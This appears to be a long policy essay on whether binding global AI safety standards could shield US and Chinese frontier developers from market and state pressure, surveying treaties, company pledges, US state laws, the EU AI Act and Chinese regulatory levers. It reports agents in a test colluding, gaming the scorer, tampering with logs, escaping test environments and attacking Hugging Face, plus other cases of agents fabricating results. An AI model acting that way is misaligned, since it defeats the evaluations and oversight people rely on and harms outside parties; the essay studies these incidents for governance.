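# Binding global safety standards for AI developers, and what they would change for Chinese firms under state direction and US firms under market pressure

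## The argument for binding global standards

Binding global safety standards for artificial intelligence are proposed legal requirements for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They would cover how a company trains, tests, secures and releases a model, and would apply in every country with a major AI industry, at present mainly the United States and China. Outsiders would check whether companies comply, and violators would be penalized. Many supporters argue that AI companies, however good their intentions, cannot be relied on to follow safety rules under opposing pressure from someone more powerful, whether that is the party-state in China (the government together with the Communist Party that directs it) or customers, investors and rivals in the United States.

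Some years ago Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Lawfare's sceptical survey of such plans. Governments took up the idea in earnest in September 2026, when 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, asked governments to coordinate common standards, and asked members of the United Nations to "explore" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described this as a call for binding oversight. That goes further than the text, which does not use the word "binding"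 or mention any penalty. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of signatories that accompanied Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

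The penalties come from other proposals. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), calls for access to global markets to depend on whether a country's domestic rules meet the global standard, as judged by an international audit. President Macron of France has similarly argued, in a message summarised in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, that market access should require agreement to the Paris Call for AI Security, a set of principles signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. AI executives have themselves offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting it once governments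 and civil society have a place in the process and the results are enforceable. The full proposal combines the leaders' requirements with the scientists' audit and sanction.

### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic in the US and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. Observers see China as slightly behind at the cutting edge, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

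Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does with an input, through repeated small adjustments over a huge body of data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For language models of the simplest design, a common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of word-pieces in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word-pieces therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training compute is useful to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which it applies.

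The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it, and cannot take it back afterwards. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese companies have typically released their models this way, although Beijing is moving towards requiring the most capable ones to be closed. American companies use Chinese models too; Airbnb reportedly runs a customer-service application on Alibaba's Qwen. So even if a country regulates what its own developers release, its firms can still download weights from developers it does not regulate.

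*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that when people say frontier AI needs standards, it is often unclear what they mean by "standards". In engineering, a technical standard is a document, normally from a specialist body, that sets out how to do or measure something, such as how to run a test and report the result. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A national law binds people and companies within that country's jurisdiction, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually reaches companies only through the laws those states then pass.

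The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* includes examples of the legal forms. The European Union's AI Act is a law, while the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on AI. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves most of the detail for later. Singapore's foreign minister has floated one on AI safeguards at the UN. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has the support of all 194 member states but does not legally bind them. Binding global standards need a treaty that commits the United States and China, national laws to implement it, and technical standards that define what a test consists of.

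Even a binding rule may not be enforceable. If a law requires companies to report serious incidents "rapidly", a company and its regulator could argue for years about whether the company had complied. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours and a definition of which incidents count, including the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm. Those terms are precise enough to establish a breach, but an enforceable rule would also need to be independently checkable and carry consequences for ignoring it.

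### The Hugging Face incident

Supporters of common rules now most readily cite a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It gave a very hard cyber test to tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. Each was supposed to work separately from the others, but about 1,200 found one another on a message board that one agent had created and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

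Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both organisations that study AI behaviour, spent six days investigating the episode, according to Platformer. The agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours, Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings on Redwood's website. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer, the program that marks the results, into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, grew out of this effort. About 700 agents joined it, a figure OpenAI called accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

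The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, as Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, concedes. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same inclinations and more skill could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. That is one executive's forecast, but the incident does at least show that a safety failure inside one company affected another that had no part in the test. It is also not the only such incident. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents built by the big AI companies did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

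OpenAI's own conduct matters as much to the argument as that of its agents. The company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to the technical report described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It announced the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026, later updated) and then brought in METR and Redwood, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Platformer observes that no rule obliged OpenAI to publish as much as it did, which means that the public knows most of what it does because the company chose to disclose it.

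None of this proves that outside pressure caused the failure. A company can overlook a warning because it is racing a rival or because its monitoring is poor. METR and Redwood's report covers how the agents collaborated, so it can't show which reason applied here.

### The four premises

The argument from failures like this one to a global rule runs as follows.

1. Pressure from outside a firm bends its safety decisions.
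2. In China that pressure comes chiefly from the state, in the United States chiefly from the market.
3. Company promises, and the law of any single country, give way under it.
4. A rule that binds both states, that outsiders check and that carries penalties would hold.

Many people assert that pressure makes AI developers less careful. Amodei writes that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom, and Guterres used the same phrase about safety standards in November, as reported in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). In the speech that Garekar covered, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named superpower rivalry and "huge financial incentives" as reasons why it is too late to call for a halt. These statements are a start, but proper evidence would be a case in which a firm dropped a stated safety rule, or dropped or shortened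 a planned test, and left some record tying the change to a rival, an investor or an official rather than to new information about the risk. The evidence would also have to show whether pressure usually makes firms less careful. Amodei's company has long held that developers can be made to compete on safety, in a "race to the top", and if he is right, some market pressure makes firms more careful.

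A working paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) draws on the history of internet governance to distinguish a "market-driven" American model from a "state-driven" Chinese one. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chinese rules that determine what data a model may be trained on, what it may generate, and what registration and review it must go through before launch. But MacCarthy argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide which models the public gets. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher, told The Straits Times that companies on both sides will press for an advantage.

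A few counterexamples would not disprove the claim that pressure on developers' safety decisions comes chiefly from the state in China and chiefly from rivals in the United States. Testing it would take a reasonably full list, for each country, of the times a developer changed a safety decision and who wanted each change. The claim about China is the reason the proposal would bind states as well as regulate firms. If rivals were the only source of pressure anywhere, a rule for companies might be enough, and it would not have to restrain governments.

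The argument groups company promises with national laws, but the two fail differently. A company can withdraw a promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive, so the evidence would be its published commitments before and after that happens. A law is harder to withdraw, but it might still fail because legislators soften it for fear of falling behind another country, regulators don't enforce it, or it doesn't reach a foreign developer that undercuts everyone else. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights organisation, denies that the laws have failed in any deep sense. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the European Union and the American government could restrain the leading companies today if they enforced existing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion and made developers liable. He argues that the prospect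 of prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct, while a global agreement takes years to negotiate. To answer him, supporters of a treaty need examples of national laws that failed under pressure even though authorities seriously enforced them, since unenforced laws support his case.

The claim that a global rule would hold is a prediction, and the other three premises don't support it, since they could all be true even if no rule would work. No such rule yet governs frontier AI, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Part of it is the history of treaties in other fields, especially whether powerful states complied when doing so put them at a disadvantage. (Balakrishnan's models for an AI institution are the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union.) The prediction also depends on whether inspectors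 can detect a forbidden training run or a skipped test, who would penalize the United States or China, and whether that party could withstand retaliation. A failure on any of these points would leave a treaty that is legally binding but as easy to break as a promise.

### Three senses of insulation

Supporters often say that binding global standards would insulate AI companies from pressure. This could mean three different kinds of protection. Suppose, for example, that three weeks before a launch, a developer discovers that its new model has broken out of a test environment, and the safety staff want two more months.

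The law might give the company a right, enforceable in court, to refuse if a ministry orders it to launch anyway. This right would not help a company whose customers are about to sign with a rival, because there is no order to refuse. It would also need careful drafting. Governments also issue instructions that make AI safer, and a company with a general right to refuse the state could refuse a safety inspection. Even a well-drafted right might go unused if the same ministry decides on the company's licences.

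The rule might instead penalize whoever applies the pressure. The company may have no right to refuse a government order and may well obey it, but the government would risk a penalty for giving it. For instance, other countries might close their markets to its AI industry, which is roughly the sanction that the IDAIS scientists have in mind. The hope is that this risk deters the government from giving the order at all. Market pressure is hard to deter this way, because customers who each prefer the faster supplier have done nothing that anyone could sensibly punish.

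The remaining option is to remove the competitive loss. If every rival has to pass the same test before launching, and has to stop when a model fails it, a cautious company loses much less by spending two months on repairs. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development relies largely on this. However, a developer in a state outside the agreement can still take the company's customers. The rule also does not change the incentives of a government determined to get the model for its own armed forces, because that government does not care whether the company's competitors are waiting too.

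Each of these protections therefore needs its own argument. Proof that American developers cut their tests short for fear of one another would be a good argument for equal rules among rivals, but it would not show that a Chinese company needs a right to refuse its ministry, or that it would dare to use one.

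## Which AI safety rules can be enforced today

None of these protections is worth much unless somebody can enforce the rule behind it. An enforceable rule has to pass four tests:

1. It creates a legal duty, so that a developer "shall" do something rather than "should".
2. Its wording is precise enough for someone to show that a developer has broken it.
3. Somebody outside the developer's control checks whether it has complied.
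4. A breach has a consequence, such as a fine or the loss of a market.

American law on foreign investment has a similar list. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can require companies to sign agreements that reduce a foreign deal's national security risk. By law these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former CFIUS official explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. "Verifiable" and "monitorable" correspond to the independent check, and "enforceable" to the consequence. The list omits duty and precise wording, but the committee's lawyers ensure both. According to the official, any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove a statement containing them false.

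CFIUS's requirements are stricter than the four tests in two ways. First, monitoring continues for as long as the agreement does, whereas under the four tests an AI developer could pass an outside evaluation on launch day and retrain the model a week later. Second, an agreement has to be effective. A law that required developers to file a one-page form about every model, and fined those who didn't, would pass all four tests without making any model safer.

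The table applies the tests to the main rules and promises as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Legal duty | Precise wording | Independent check | Consequence | Firms it reaches | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | No | Partly; each firm sets its own limits | No | None | Mostly Western firms, one Chinese developer at the summit | None |
| Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | No | No | No | None stated, but a ministry stands behind them | 17 Chinese firms | None |
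| White House accord (September 2026) | No | No | An outside auditor, with no common method | None | Six US firms | None |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Partly; it names specific dangers | No | None | Developers in China | None, as it is guidance |
| US state laws (California's as the example) | Yes | Mostly | No outside audit | Civil fines | Large developers doing business in the state | Several states are investigating |
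| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify | No; mostly principles | Review by the member states | No fines | Firms acting for public authorities; the US has signed, China has not | None |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Yes | Partly | Yes, though developers still supply most of the evidence | Fines, restriction or recall | US and Chinese firms that supply the EU | Requests for information, no fine |

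Only the EU's AI Act passes every test, and it has not yet been shown to do so in practice. Most of the other rules fail the test of independent checking, a common weakness worldwide. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss checks that are not made public.

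### Company promises in Seoul and Beijing

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced safety commitments by 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each company agreed to decide which capabilities were too dangerous and to plan what it would do if a model reached them. Because each company sets its own limits, it can also change them, and no outsider has the power to block the change.

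Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign the Seoul commitments. The others were not necessarily opposed to the idea, since DeepSeek and 16 more Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two documents and finds similar and sometimes identical language, for example on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models but lacks the Seoul document's focus on red lines, perhaps because Beijing did not want to appear to be restraining an industry it was counting on for growth.

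Neither document creates a legal duty, but the Chinese promises may influence companies more than the Seoul ones. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and a ministry-guided industry alliance led the work. Singer points out that the same alliance produced a self-discipline pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has some reason to treat a voluntary pledge as an early draft of a law. But this incentive is a form of state pressure, and the company would have just as much reason to abandon the pledge if the ministry's priorities changed.

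### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with one executive each from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

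The accord describes four layers of control: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed. These controls include making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this, so the provision addresses a real problem.

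The accord's wording is too weak to make it an enforceable rule. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the former CFIUS official found the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards. The companies also state that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it, which is a little firmer than the official suggests. Still, nobody could prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

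The outside audit is the most promising part. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can apparently choose its own auditor, who may go easy on it in the hope of being hired again. A company that falsely advertised an audit might face a deception claim under American consumer law, but only for the false statement, so it could skip the audit and avoid the claim by not advertising one.

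Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing aspect". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law later. The official's most serious complaint is that, until then, nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial incentives. A signatory that delays a launch to finish an audit bears the whole cost.

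### China's Framework 3.0

TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 3.0 lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. On paper, the Chinese government is worried about much the same dangers as the American companies. But the framework is guidance, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express, and it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to continuing access to training.

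China has binding rules for generative AI services, including a filing system for services open to the public. Officials can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, a stronger formal power than the White House accord gives anyone. These duties apply only if a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Zhao notes that publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service. If so, a Chinese developer could release a dangerous open-weight model worldwide without triggering the duties that apply to a chatbot in Shanghai.

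The committee also released a guide to deploying AI agents securely in July 2026, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on a second guide, about developing them. Neither guide is a mandatory national standard.

### American state laws

In the United States, binding duties on frontier developers come from state legislation, and the main states to follow are California, New York and Illinois. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. These companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

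California has in effect turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. A company still decides which risks are dangerous, but the state can now fine it for ignoring its own framework. The law does not require an outside audit, so the state depends largely on what companies and whistleblowers tell it. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face attack would not have qualified on that ground. However, a separate provision covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

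New York's RAISE Act has a tighter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. State laws can apply to foreign companies that do business in the state, though California's revenue threshold probably exempts smaller Chinese developers. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, said in November that several American states were investigating the summer's incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

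*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would codify recent and pending state laws. Such a law could extend the duties in those state laws nationwide. Unless the state laws already include an outside check, the federal law would have to add one to pass all four tests.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only treaty on the list. It covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, but excludes national defence. Member states have more freedom in how they deal with other companies. The treaty contains principles such as transparency and accountability, requires risk assessments, and leaves oversight to a conference of the member states.

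The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so the convention does not bind the country, and China has not signed. Even if both countries became full members, the convention would do little about a frontier developer that skipped a safety test. Its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it prescribes no particular test for frontier models.

### The EU AI Act

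The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. All providers must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties as testing the model (including deliberate attempts to find weaknesses), reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. The stricter duties also apply to developers who release their models under an open licence.

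These are real duties, but some are so vague that two engineers could easily disagree about whether a company had reduced a risk enough. A voluntary code of practice fills in many details, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but can argue that it does so in another way.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the duties. It can evaluate a model itself and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

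Independent checking is the weak point here as well. The Commission is still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups say that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Virkkunen told journalists that companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

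#### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked some of the most advanced developers about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their stricter duties.

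The Commission then questioned OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic over its Claude model, which had broken into three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

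OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the European Commission's requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. So in its first four months of enforcement, the Commission had not found a breach or fined anyone.

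After four months, it is too early to call this a failure. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large platforms, more than two years after the law's duties began to apply. The Commission is evidently willing to punish a powerful American company, but it acts slowly. Frontier developers can release several models in two years, so a similarly delayed fine over the first model would come too late to affect how the others were tested.

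#### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the Act's exemption, which generally covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

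The Commission could also argue that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If this argument succeeds, regulators could examine how a company tests its next model once any of its models is covered. But if the law goes no further than the official's reading, a company could run a reckless test with no legal risk under the Act as long as nothing escaped. Even an escape might not fall under the Act if it damaged only an Australian website.

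Matthias Spielkamp argues that existing laws would be enough if the authorities enforced them. Nobody yet knows whether the most relevant of those laws covers the most relevant conduct, and a ruling that it does not would weaken his argument.

### Does the EU already set the global standard?

Foreign developers must obey the AI Act to supply their models in the EU. Some people conclude that a global standard already exists, because few companies want to lose such a rich market, and those that have paid for the European tests may as well use the results everywhere. The Commission has sent binding requests for information to several Chinese firms as well as American ones, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Act therefore reaches further than the White House accord or China's Framework 3.0, each of which applies to developers in only one of the two countries.

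However, a company that receives a request has not necessarily met a safety standard. The Commission asked most of the companies it contacted about copyright and training summaries, and it has not published their names, so the Chinese firms may not have had to answer anything about dangerous capabilities. The Act also gives developers extra time to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

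A company can also keep a product out of Europe, at least for a while. Microsoft delayed the European launch of its AI assistant because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, while selling it elsewhere. A frontier model may be most dangerous before it is sold, when its developer is testing it or using it internally. A developer could also train a model for its own country's armed forces, and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

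More fundamentally, the Act regulates companies and doesn't forbid the US or Chinese government to order a launch. A company that obeyed such an order at home would be no worse off under European law as long as it kept the model out of Europe. The EU acts as though its own law is not enough. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterm elections in November, and Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

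#### The objection that European rules help China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, believes that foreign regulation already goes too far. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* says that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which designated five American companies as gatekeepers but only one Chinese service. American companies have also paid 83% of all fines under the bloc's data protection law, though they account for only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. ITIF argues that Chinese rivals carry no comparable burden at home and gain ground while American engineers work on compliance.

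Most of this evidence concerns laws other than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act is designed to target the largest platforms, which are mostly American, whereas the AI Act's stricter duties depend on the model. The AI Act fines of up to 7% of revenue that ITIF also warns about are for prohibited practices such as social scoring. The maximum for breaking the duties on general-purpose models is 3%.

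Chinese firms are also supervised at home. China's internet regulator sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to question executives about whether they had leaked sensitive data by routing users' prompts through Claude, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. That is more intrusive than anything in the White House accord, but it concerns data security, so it only partly answers ITIF's point. American developers do bear an extra burden if they must test for Europe while Chinese developers can treat the safety testing in Framework 3.0 as optional.

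ITIF could also object to the AI Act's enforcement record so far, because the only two companies known to face formal proceedings are American. They attracted attention largely by disclosing their own incidents. A Chinese or American developer that had a similar escape and kept it secret might have faced no questions. The remedy is an inspector who can find unreported incidents in both China and the United States.

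## Chinese AI firms between state directives and the market

Inspecting a Chinese developer would achieve little if someone outside the company could overrule its safety staff afterward. The party-state can do this through published laws and through requests from officials that may never be written down.

### Filing before launch

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government departments issued in July 2023. They cover only services offered to the public, not research or purely internal use.

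The draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before opening its service to the public. The final text requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). That wording is still broad, because almost any general chatbot can influence what people think.

The provider tests its own model and submits a report when it files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a 2024 document available in English from the Emerging Technology Observatory, sets out the procedure. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse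 and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists the kinds of risk the document covers: first violations of core socialist values, then discrimination, breaches of commercial law, infringement of others' rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialised services such as medical information. "Safety" here mostly concerns what a model tells its users, so a model that could break out of its test environment might pass easily.

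*Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, calls the assessment a "pivotal step" for entering the market. Officials can hold a product back for as long as they keep finding fault with the report. The filing doesn't give them the power to make a company launch early, although they could approve a weak report if they wanted a product out quickly.

### The duty to assist intelligence work

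Western critics of Chinese technology companies often cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Under Article 16, officers with the required documents can enter restricted premises, question people and examine or collect files. Anyone who obstructs them risks a warning, up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

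The same law requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations. It also bars them from exceeding their powers and allows anyone to report them for doing so. These provisions may give a company little protection. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* points out that the law requires the agencies to support Party rule and does not name the services it governs.

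The law's effect on AI safety depends largely on what counts as intelligence work. Article 2 describes it as supplying information for major national decisions and helping to prevent threats to national security. An agency could probably use that description to demand access to an unreleased model or to a foreign user's prompts. Using it to make a company release a model before its tests are finished would be much harder to justify. There seems to be no public case of an agency using the law to change how an AI developer tests its models, but the duty of secrecy means that a company could not lawfully disclose one.

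### Party committees and state shareholdings

The Communist Party's constitution also calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee has a leading role and discusses major decisions before the board takes them. Most frontier developers are private companies, where the party organisation's formal job is to carry out party policy and see that the company obeys the law. It has no written right to decide when a model launches. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence it has in practice, since senior managers may sit on it.

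State bodies have also bought small stakes with unusual rights, often called "golden shares". In 2021 an entity partly owned by a fund linked to the CAC took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, a right that an ordinary investor with 1% could not expect. ByteDance has said that it needed the arrangement to get licences for its Chinese news and video apps, and that the arrangement does not affect its business abroad. One director in three hears about plans early and can object to them, but cannot block them alone unless the subsidiary's articles provide a veto.

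No party committee or state-appointed director appears in the public record of the cases below. Either would be an obvious choice for officials who wanted to pass on an instruction without writing it down.

### Resources and informal instructions

Companies also listen to the state because it gives them resources, investment and business. Zhu describes a "national AI team" of 23 companies that the government has chosen to build open platforms for smaller ones. In return, the members get resources they would struggle to get otherwise, such as space for Baidu to test autonomous vehicles, public medical data for Tencent, and data on city infrastructure for Alibaba. Cities also invest directly. In March 2025, funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, the developer that signed the Seoul commitments. Government offices and state-owned companies are also customers, and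 they can take their business elsewhere.

A company that depends on this support has good reason to follow even an informal request from officials. Chinese regulators have long used "window guidance", in which they make requests orally and publish nothing. They can also summon executives for an "interview". Some recent rules give these interviews a legal basis. Under the rules on human-like AI, for example, five agencies may summon a company's head after a security incident, and the company must then correct the problem, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

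### Directives that impose caution

The best-documented directive to Chinese AI companies required them to be more careful. In April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies published rules, effective 15 July, on services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules do not apply to customer service, work assistants, education or scientific research.

According to Latham & Watkins' article-by-article summary, a provider may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, or encourage any user to become emotionally dependent. It must remind users every two hours how long they have been talking, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be in danger. It must assess the service's safety and send the report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000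 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done this assessment before they list the app. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a negligible amount for ByteDance, but in serious cases officials can order a company to stop offering the service.

The largest platforms acted before the deadline. Tencent removed custom characters from its assistant, Yuanbao, in June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen told users it would disable its human-like agents on 10 July and its other agent functions five days later. ByteDance's Doubao announced that it would do the same on 15 July. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Doubao had more than 300 million monthly users. These "agents" were role-playing and language-practice characters, which China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms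 to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes from autonomous agents that carry out tasks.

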